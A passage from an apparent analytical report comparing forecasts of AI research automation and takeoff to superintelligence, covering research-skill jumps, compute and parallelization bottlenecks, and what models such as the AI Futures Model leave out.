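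At an uplift of 2,000, a million human-only years would still take 500 calendar years. No developer would wait that long instead of buying more chips, so the upper bound is best read as a chance that better software alone would not be enough. The lower bound allows the last step to take 0.01 years, or less than four days, which leaves almost no time to train a new system.

The forecast's upper limit of 56 calendar years for the SAR-to-SIAR step seems to be a misprint. At an average uplift of 64, 380 human-only years would take about six calendar years. The forecast's 90th-percentile date for a SIAR is 2034, so the limit was probably meant to be 5.6 years.

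### Where general ability enters

Up to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast measures only skill at AI research. It adds all other cognitive work in the last step, to superintelligence. They measure that step in multiples of the jump from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a SIAR, which is twice the jump from a median researcher to a top one.

Part of the last step, from SIAR to ASI, is further progress in AI research. The median-to-top jump for a SIAR is measured inside one company, but for ASI it starts from the median professional in the whole field, who is weaker than the company's median researcher, so each jump is longer. If the field's median professional were only as good as the company's worst researcher, and that researcher were as far below the company's median as the best is above it, each jump would be twice as long, and ASI would need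 one more SAR-to-SIAR jump in research skill. The forecasters thought the field's median professional was a bit better than that, so they allowed a bit less than one jump.

The forecasters added about half a jump for all other cognitive tasks combined, because they expected many research skills to carry over. This brought the total to 1.25 jumps, which implies about 0.75 for research. They then raised the total to 1.5, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5, to allow for a change in *r*. They describe this change as *r* "increasing", but only a falling *r* would lengthen the step, and elsewhere they expect *r* to fall.

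One SAR-to-SIAR jump multiplies the research stock by 2.25, from 15 to 33.75. If ASI takes *n* further jumps, the human-only years are

33.75 × (2.25ⁿ − 1)

The formula gives 28 years for 0.75 jumps and 59 for 1.25, so including all other cognitive work adds about 31 years. At an uplift of 250, those 31 years shrink to about six weeks. For the full 1.5 jumps, the result is 80 years, somewhat below the simulation's median of 95. The table shows the results if the other tasks require more than half a jump. The forecasters did not publish these figures, which are point calculations from their formula with the research part fixed at 0.75 jumps.

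| Jumps for all other cognitive tasks | Extra human-only years | Extra time at an uplift of 250 | Extra time at an uplift of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 6 weeks | 6 days |
| 1 | 78 | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 250 | 1 year | 7 weeks |
| 3 | 640 | 2.6 years | 4 months |
| 5 | 3,500 | 14 years | Under 2 years |

Doubling the half-jump would not change the forecast much. If it were five jumps instead, ten times the forecasters' guess, it would determine the whole length of takeoff. The total would then be 5.75 jumps, which is still inside the forecasters' 80% interval.

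The 14-year figure assumes that the system gets no better at research while it learns everything else. If uplift rose gradually from 250 to 2,000, as in the forecast, the whole last step would take about six years. Which estimate is closer depends on why the system lacks the other skills. If it needs to be more intelligent in general, that improvement should also make it a better researcher, and uplift would keep rising. If it needs skills specific to sales or law, learning them would do little for AI research.

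Human-only years also can't represent a delay that research doesn't shorten, such as the real-world practice that Reed thinks most jobs require. If learning a job takes five years of seeing how customers react, it takes five years whether the uplift is 250 or 2,000, so no number of jumps in the table describes that delay correctly.

### How the December 2025 model converts research skill

The newer model also uses research skill alone to estimate the dates of TED-AI (the expert-level milestone) and ASI, with a conversion that the AI Futures Project calls very rough.

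A reader's summary below *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* shows that the conversion has a setting for how many median-to-top jumps above a SAR a system must be to count as TED-AI. A SIAR is two such jumps above a SAR, so TED-AI arrives before the SIAR if the setting is below 2 and after it if above 2. The summary lists this setting among those that could stretch the time from an Automated Coder (AC) to ASI beyond six and a half years.

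The model's equations give a rough idea of what each jump requires. In Lifland's December median case, one jump multiplies taste by 3.7, and taste rises as effective compute to the power 0.248, so a jump takes about a 200-fold increase in effective compute. If only taste is improving, each doubling of uplift takes 1.2 times as long as the last, and each jump about 1.4 times as long as the last. Moving the TED-AI requirement from one jump to two would then make the time from SAR to TED-AI about 2.4 times as long, or 1.8 times as long with Kokotajlo's faster growth in taste. The conversion therefore matters more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

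The same arithmetic suggests that 19 human-only years from SAR to SIAR was optimistic. Two jumps need about a 38,000-fold rise in effective compute, all of it from software if the developer gets no more chips. With research effort constant, the December equation for software efficiency gives

years = (38,000^β − 1) / (βg)

where β is 0.315 and *g* is the growth rate at the start. If software efficiency is growing fivefold a year at that point, *g* is about 1.6 and the answer is about 53 years. This combines inputs from different forecasts, but it fits with the newer model's slower median takeoff.

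A 38,000-fold gain in software efficiency may also be impossible. GATE would rule it out by default, because it limits software efficiency to 10,000 times today's level. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider that limit far too low and note that Davidson's model allows a trillionfold gain.

According to the AI Futures Project, its newer model assigns less probability than the old one to both very fast and very slow takeoffs because a developer that keeps adding chips is less likely to get stuck. The newer model still gives a 38% chance that the takeoff from superhuman coder (SC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is at least as fast as the *AI 2027* median. But extra chips enter the model as a boost to AI research, and more compute doesn't by itself show that an AI system has learned another profession.

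The newer definition of ASI also replaces the real median professional in each job with a hypothetical one: the median person if everyone who has taken the SAT, the American university entrance test, had trained for that job. This keeps the standard from depending on how large or selective a profession is. The *AI 2027* estimate of slightly less than one jump for research concerned real machine-learning professionals, so it can't be carried over directly.

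### What a separate track for general abilities would need

A model could instead simulate general ability alongside research skill. Let A be research skill and G be skill at other work, both measured in SAR-to-SIAR jumps. A simple equation for G is

dG/dt = κ × dA/dt + D

The number κ is how much of each gain in research skill transfers to other work. D is how much the system gains each year from training and experience in other fields, regardless of changes in its research skill.

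The half-jump in *AI 2027* corresponds to a κ of 1 and a D of 0, meaning general ability stays half a jump behind research skill and rises at the same rate. With weaker transfer, the gap widens. Suppose a SIAR's general ability starts half a jump behind its research skill and has to rise by 1.25 jumps to reach ASI. If κ is 0.5, research skill has to rise by 2.5 jumps, which takes about 220 human-only years under the stock formula, or 11 months at an uplift of 250. If κ is 0.25, reaching ASI takes about 1,900 human-only years, or nearly eight calendar years at the same uplift.

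If nothing transfers and D is a quarter of a jump a year, the system takes five years however large the uplift is. More research would then shorten takeoff only by increasing D, for example by helping the system learn more from each customer. The model would need to limit how much research can increase D in fields where results take months to appear.

The model would also need a starting value for G, since AI systems already do some other jobs well, and a value for D before the SAR arrives.

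A single value of G still isn't enough for the milestones, because TED-AI and ASI both require competence across 95% of remote jobs. Suppose the typical job needs half a jump beyond research skill but one job in twenty needs more than two. The date then depends on the two-jump job, which in the table above adds a year instead of six weeks at an uplift of 250. To choose these settings, a forecaster needs to know how the distances vary between jobs, not just their average. Jobs with the least data and the slowest feedback will probably determine when the system reaches 95%, and κ and D are also hardest to estimate for those jobs.

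## How far the dates move when a model is changed

The AI Futures Model has no separate track for general abilities, so its developers can't compute how far adding one would move its forecast dates. They have published the effects of many other changes, some of which moved a forecast by years. Most of the published changes concern compute, data or the returns to research rather than skills.

### Why the superhuman coder moved by five years

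The AI Futures Project has explained its largest revision in detail. With every setting at its median, the simpler *AI 2027* method gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder (SC), assuming that time horizon grows faster than exponentially. The December 2025 model gives December 2031 on the same assumption. Four changes account for the five years:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Early AI systems speed up research less | About 2 years |
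| New values for other settings, mostly about time horizon | About 1 year |
| The company's compute and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Research needs experiment compute as well as labour | About 1 year |

These figures are rounded, and because the changes interact, the share of each may depend on the order in which the authors made them.

The two-year change comes from correcting two errors. One was that the old model left out diminishing returns, so AI that doubled the speed of software research would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. In the new model, faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose human research would keep software efficiency growing fivefold a year, and AI then permanently doubles research effort. If β, which measures how hard it is to find new ideas, is 0.315, software efficiency grows twice as fast at first, but only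 43% faster after one year and 22% faster after two. A milestone that was six years of software progress away would arrive after 4.7 years, compared with three years in the old model.

The other error was in AI R&D uplift in the years before the SC. The old model assumed that when effective compute was halfway to an SC on a log scale, uplift was halfway too, also on a log scale. If uplift starts at 1 and an SC has an uplift of 5, the halfway value is 2.2. The new model gives much lower values. With one author's settings, uplift is only 1.1 in December 2025. A bug caused about half of the difference between the models, and an optimistic choice of formula caused the rest.

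None of the four changes adds a skill that an SC must have. Lifland sets the required time horizon partly to allow for missing skills, so they could have contributed to the delay that way, but the authors don't list that setting separately. They attribute 0.6 years of the delay to time horizons at an 80% success rate growing more slowly than they had expected. They note that this comparison leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's good result at a 50% success rate.

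The corrections improved the model but may have made its forecast date less accurate. By November 2026, the authors thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was likely in 2027, much closer to the old model's date than to the new one's. If they are right, the corrected errors had partly cancelled out other errors, such as too slow a growth rate for time horizon.

Updating a model's data can move its forecast date even further than changing its equations. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally predicted human-level AI around 2040, but with newer figures for compute and algorithms it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

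### Slower growth in compute

The one-year delay from slower growth in compute and staff could be too small. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* considers what happens if each tenfold increase in a company's stock of chips adds a year to the time needed to build the next one. A very large cluster that would arrive around 2030 if past growth continued would then arrive around 2035.

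A five-year delay in the cluster would not delay AI milestones by five years. Epoch AI's calculation covers a company's whole stock of compute, and a company could keep increasing its training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share, though this would leave less for experiments. In the AI Futures Model, once coding is no longer the constraint, a company with a tenth of its planned experiment compute makes progress about 4.5 times as slowly.

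Some readers doubted that a forecast should track these inputs so closely. One pointed out in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that progress in computer chips before 2010 fits a straight line slightly better against calendar time than against cumulative investment, so a forecaster who adjusted for investment in 1990 might have done worse than one who simply extended the line. Another reader cited Nagy and colleagues' 2013 comparison of 62 technologies, in which cumulative production predicted falling costs slightly better than time did. The two methods are hard to tell apart while inputs grow steadily, but their forecasts diverge when growth slows.

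### What the Automated Coder date depends on

In the December model, three settings have the largest effect on the date of the Automated Coder (AC): how superexponential time horizon growth is, how quickly the horizon doubles now, and what horizon an AC needs. All three concern one measure of coding. The first alone can move the AC date from 2028 to 2049, as Kwa complained when he wrote his simpler model.

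A reader of the December announcement argued that this setting has more effect than it should. If an AC needs a certain level of effective compute, an upward curve in time horizon means AI systems will have a longer horizon when they reach that level, but it doesn't change the level. In the model, however, an AC arrives when the horizon reaches a fixed length. A steeper curve reaches that length sooner, so the model gives an earlier AC date even if AI systems are no better at replacing coders.

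The objection is sound unless the forecaster also changes the required horizon. Kokotajlo had a similar doubt about his own test, in which assuming pure exponential growth delayed the AC by five years. He wasn't sure he should have kept the other settings fixed, because someone who believes in exponential growth must mean something different by a horizon of a given length.

The present doubling time is uncertain because nobody knows whether the faster progress since 2024 will last. Kokotajlo thought the speedup came mainly from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, and that they couldn't keep up that pace once it made up most of their training compute. A reader quoted an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total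 cost by a million. If Kokotajlo was right, extending the recent trend will give a date that is too early.

The dates move less under the coding-uplift method, which the AI Futures Project added in August 2026. With Kokotajlo's medians, uplift minus 1 has to double 4.2 times before an AC arrives. That takes about 15 months if each doubling takes three and a half months, and about 30 months if each takes seven. Doubling the growth rate therefore makes the date about 15 months earlier, which is a large change but much smaller than the 21 years that one time-horizon setting could produce.

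### What the length of takeoff depends on

The time from AC to artificial superintelligence (ASI) depends most on how quickly AI research taste improves as effective compute grows. A reader's summary of the model's sensitivity analysis lists other settings that could each stretch this time beyond six and a half years:

- **How far above a SAR a system must be to count as TED-AI, the expert-level milestone.** This is the only setting on the list that stands for abilities outside AI research.
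- **The growth rate of software efficiency in 2024.** It sets how much progress a given amount of research effort produces.
- **The gap in taste between median and top researchers.** A larger gap makes each step up the scale more valuable.
- **The slowdown from having a tenth of the experiment compute.** It determines how much a shortage of chips holds research back.
- **The research speed with unlimited coders.** The authors are very unsure of this ceiling.
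- **The research taste of the first AC.** An AC with good taste is already close to being a SAR.

With Lifland's December settings, an AI system that starts with the research taste of a median researcher needs about 200 times its initial effective compute to match the best researcher. A system that starts one standard deviation higher needs only about 36 times its initial effective compute. If effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, the first system takes about two years and the second about 1.4 years, not counting any acceleration from AI.

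The AC date itself also affects how long takeoff lasts. One reader noticed that changing how superexponentially time horizon grows, a setting meant for the period before the AC, lengthened the time from AC to ASI from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the model's developers suspected that this happened only because compute grows more slowly in later years, so he delayed the AC in two ways to check. Changing the same setting put the AC in January 2040 and ASI in March 2044. Lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead put them in December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff took four years and two months in both runs.

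He added that the settings might also affect how efficient AI coders are when takeoff starts, though he thought compute growth mattered more. Whichever matters more, adding a missing requirement for the AC in this model delays the start of takeoff and then slows it, so ASI is delayed by more than the AC is.

Kokotajlo was not convinced that reality works this way. If the AC arrives late, companies will already have vast amounts of compute. The first methods to succeed will probably also use compute inefficiently, leaving much room for quick improvement. So he thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast.

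### How the authors correct for what they omit

Lifland forecasts a later AC date than his model does, but a faster takeoff. In December 2025, he adjusted the model's median AC date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly for two reasons. First, the model might contain mistakes that nobody had found yet. In April 2025, he had forecast the SC for 2030 when his model gave December 2028, and eight months later he was glad that he had. He made a smaller correction this time because the new model had been tested more thoroughly. Second, data could hold research back if AI-generated data is a poor substitute for real data.

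He didn't say how much of the year and a half came from each reason. The correction for unknown mistakes also rests on a single earlier case, and more recent evidence has made that case less persuasive. He moved the slow end of his range (the 90th percentile) from 2062 to 2085, much further than he moved the median. Kokotajlo also widened his range, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no human-level AI by 2050.

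For takeoff, Lifland raised the chance of getting from AC to ASI within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. Thirteen of the 17 extra percentage points therefore fall between one and three years. His main reason was that the model leaves out automated hardware research, automated chip production and automation of the wider economy. This fits the timing, because all three take longer than software to have an effect, though he thought a year might be enough for them to matter.

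Hardware automation would matter most in simulations that would otherwise slow down. In Lifland's median case, a company needs about a third more experiment compute for each doubling of uplift to maintain its pace. If uplift doubles every six months, the company needs about 1.8 times as many chips each year. Kwa projected that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly. AI that speeds up chip production could therefore keep some takeoffs from slowing in the 2030s.

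Lifland's other reason was that companies with vast numbers of AI coders could switch to research that needs more labour and fewer experiments. He thought unknown mistakes would probably make takeoff slower, but the reasons to expect a faster takeoff seemed stronger to him.

Halstead used explicit rules instead of choosing new percentages. For each simulation in August 2026, he randomly capped the time from AC to TED-AI at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with each option equally likely. A simulated takeoff of more than five years then had only a 50% chance of staying above five. He added the caps because he thought hardware automation would make such long takeoffs quite unlikely.

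Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for sequential steps that the model leaves out. One step of this kind, the time to train a new system with better algorithms, had recently been added to the model. The rules are easy to inspect, but he chose the limits and their probabilities by judgement, as Lifland did with his percentages.

Halstead also suggested that the AC may have a requirement the model leaves out, which he called "epistemics and alignment". AI coders need to judge evidence well and do what the company intends, or people will have to keep checking their work. He thought the coding-uplift trend already reflected this problem, which had reduced uplift so far, but that the trend could slow if technical skill improves faster than trustworthiness. He lowered his chance of an AC by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, though he gave no separate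 figure for this requirement. He also expected more spending on chips than the model assumed, which would make the AC date earlier.

### How large the ceilings are

Leaving experiment compute out of the old SC forecast shifted its date by about one year. The same omission could have a much larger effect after the SC, when labour becomes abundant. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the standard formula for inputs that can partly replace one another, with a substitution parameter ρ of −0.2. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold without more compute.

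The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. If labour and compute have equal weight, it is 2^(−1/ρ). The table applies different ceilings to the step from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated would take today's researchers 19 years. The table assumes that these researchers get unlimited labour and no other help.

| ρ | Maximum speed-up | Shortest time for the step |
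|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,000 | 1 week |
| −0.2 | 32 | 7 months |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 3.4 years |
| −1 | 2 | 9.5 years |

No forecaster has good evidence for ρ at such extreme amounts of labour, so this calculation alone allows anything from a week to almost a decade. Better research taste could shorten all these times.

A skill that AI systems lack can create a similar ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how much research capacity a company would have if AI could do a share α of the tasks, people had to do the rest, and compute were unlimited:

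maximum capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is human labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, equal to 1/(1 − ρ). With the AI Futures Model's value for coding tasks (ρ = −2, so σ = 1/3), the company's maximum capacity is 11 times its human labour if people must do 20% of the tasks, 32 times if they must do 10%, and 1,000 times if they must do 1%. These figures assume people move to the tasks AI can't do.

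Capacity also can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI systems. If AI systems supply 20 times as much labour as people, the total is at most 21 times human labour, well below the ceiling of 89 with 5% of tasks left. A missing skill of this size has most of its effect after the number of AI workers has grown. A forecast that omits it can therefore match the early years well and still predict a takeoff that is much too fast.

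### Limits on parallel research

More labour also helps only if researchers can divide the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that growth models have left this out. They include diminishing returns but still assume that a company can make research go as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again.

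Trammell, who leads Epoch AI's economics research, calls the missing quantity parallelization technology. It includes whatever helps a company to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software that manages teams of AI agents. The amount of research effort that counts is then

effective research input = min(N, P)

where N is the total supply of researchers and other inputs, and P is how much of it the company can use at once. In the past, he thinks, N was usually the smaller number. If automation makes N grow extremely fast, P could become the limit.

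He identifies two obstacles in AI research. The first is that experiments contain calculations that depend on earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. The second is that a company can't try every possible system at once. A system with 10 trillion parameters of one bit each could take 2^(10 trillion) forms, and storing them all would require a structure far too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

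The second obstacle is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. This is harder for copies of one system because they share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI systems can share code and records instantly and don't need years of training, so automation could cause a large one-time increase in P. Developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied than human teams.

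What happens next depends on how quickly P grows. Trammell gives three cases and no estimate in years, but the formula for the returns to software research, *r*, can show roughly how much the limit might matter. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but multiplies the number the company can use by only 2^p. The next doubling then takes

2^(1/r − p)

times as long as the last one. The table uses an *r* of 1.4, a first doubling of three months and a fixed supply of chips, and assumes that P is the limit from the start in every row except the first.

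| Growth of P, *p* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 18% shorter | 14 months |
| 0.8 | 6% shorter | 23 months |
| 0.71 | The same | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 8% longer | 44 months |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's cases. If P keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual result holds. If P grows somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but less. If P grows only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation speeds up research but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

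Data on how fast algorithms have improved can't show which row is right, because they come from a period when P was probably not the limit. Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. The experiment would show how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones start to duplicate work, and how much that number can rise with better coordination tools.

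Trammell acknowledges that the limit applies less to takeoffs that come from better research taste. A company whose AI researchers make better choices can progress faster without using more researchers, but it would still have to wait for each experiment to finish. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he wanted to think more about such limits on speed, since the AI Futures Model assumed that the constraint would be a shortage of experiment compute.

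### The omissions compared

The table lists omissions from several models, so the date shifts can't be added up into a single correction. A forecast will be too early if it leaves out a limiting input, meaning one whose scarcity slows research, and too late if it leaves out an accelerating input.

| What a model leaves out | Role | Effect on the forecast | Size | Computed or judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
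| Diminishing returns and the weakness of early AI help (*AI 2027*) | Limit on an accelerating input | SC too early | About 2 years | Computed |
| Experiment compute (*AI 2027*) | Limiting input | SC too early | About 1 year | Computed |
| Slower growth of compute and staff (*AI 2027*) | Limiting input | SC too early | About 1 year | Computed from projections |
| Work beyond benchmarks, such as complex code and vague instructions | Requirement | SC too early | 13 to 16 months | Computed from judged gaps |
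| Data shortages and unknown mistakes | Limiting input and model error | AC too early | About 1.5 years together | Judged by Lifland |
| Trustworthiness of AI coders | Requirement | AC too early if it lags behind technical skill | Unknown | Neither |
| Continual learning and data efficiency | Disputed requirement | SAR too early, or no effect | Unknown | Neither |
| Research taste beyond the human range | Accelerating input | Takeoff too slow | Not measured separately | Neither |
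| Automated hardware research, chip production and wider economy | Accelerating input | Takeoff too slow | Main reason for raising the chance of AC to ASI within 3 years from 43% to 60% | Judged by Lifland |
| Time to train new systems | Limiting input | Takeoff too fast | Takeoff somewhat slower when included | Computed |
| Other steps that must happen in sequence | Limiting input | Takeoff too fast | At least 6 months for takeoff in a quarter of simulations | Judged by Halstead |
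| Limits on parallel research | Limiting input | Takeoff too fast if the limit applies | Unknown | Neither |
| Abilities outside AI research | Requirement for TED-AI and ASI | TED-AI and ASI too early | 6 weeks for half a jump or 1 year for two, at an uplift of 250 | Computed from a judged distance |
| Practice in the real world | Disputed requirement for TED-AI and ASI | TED-AI and ASI too early, or no effect | Unknown | Neither |
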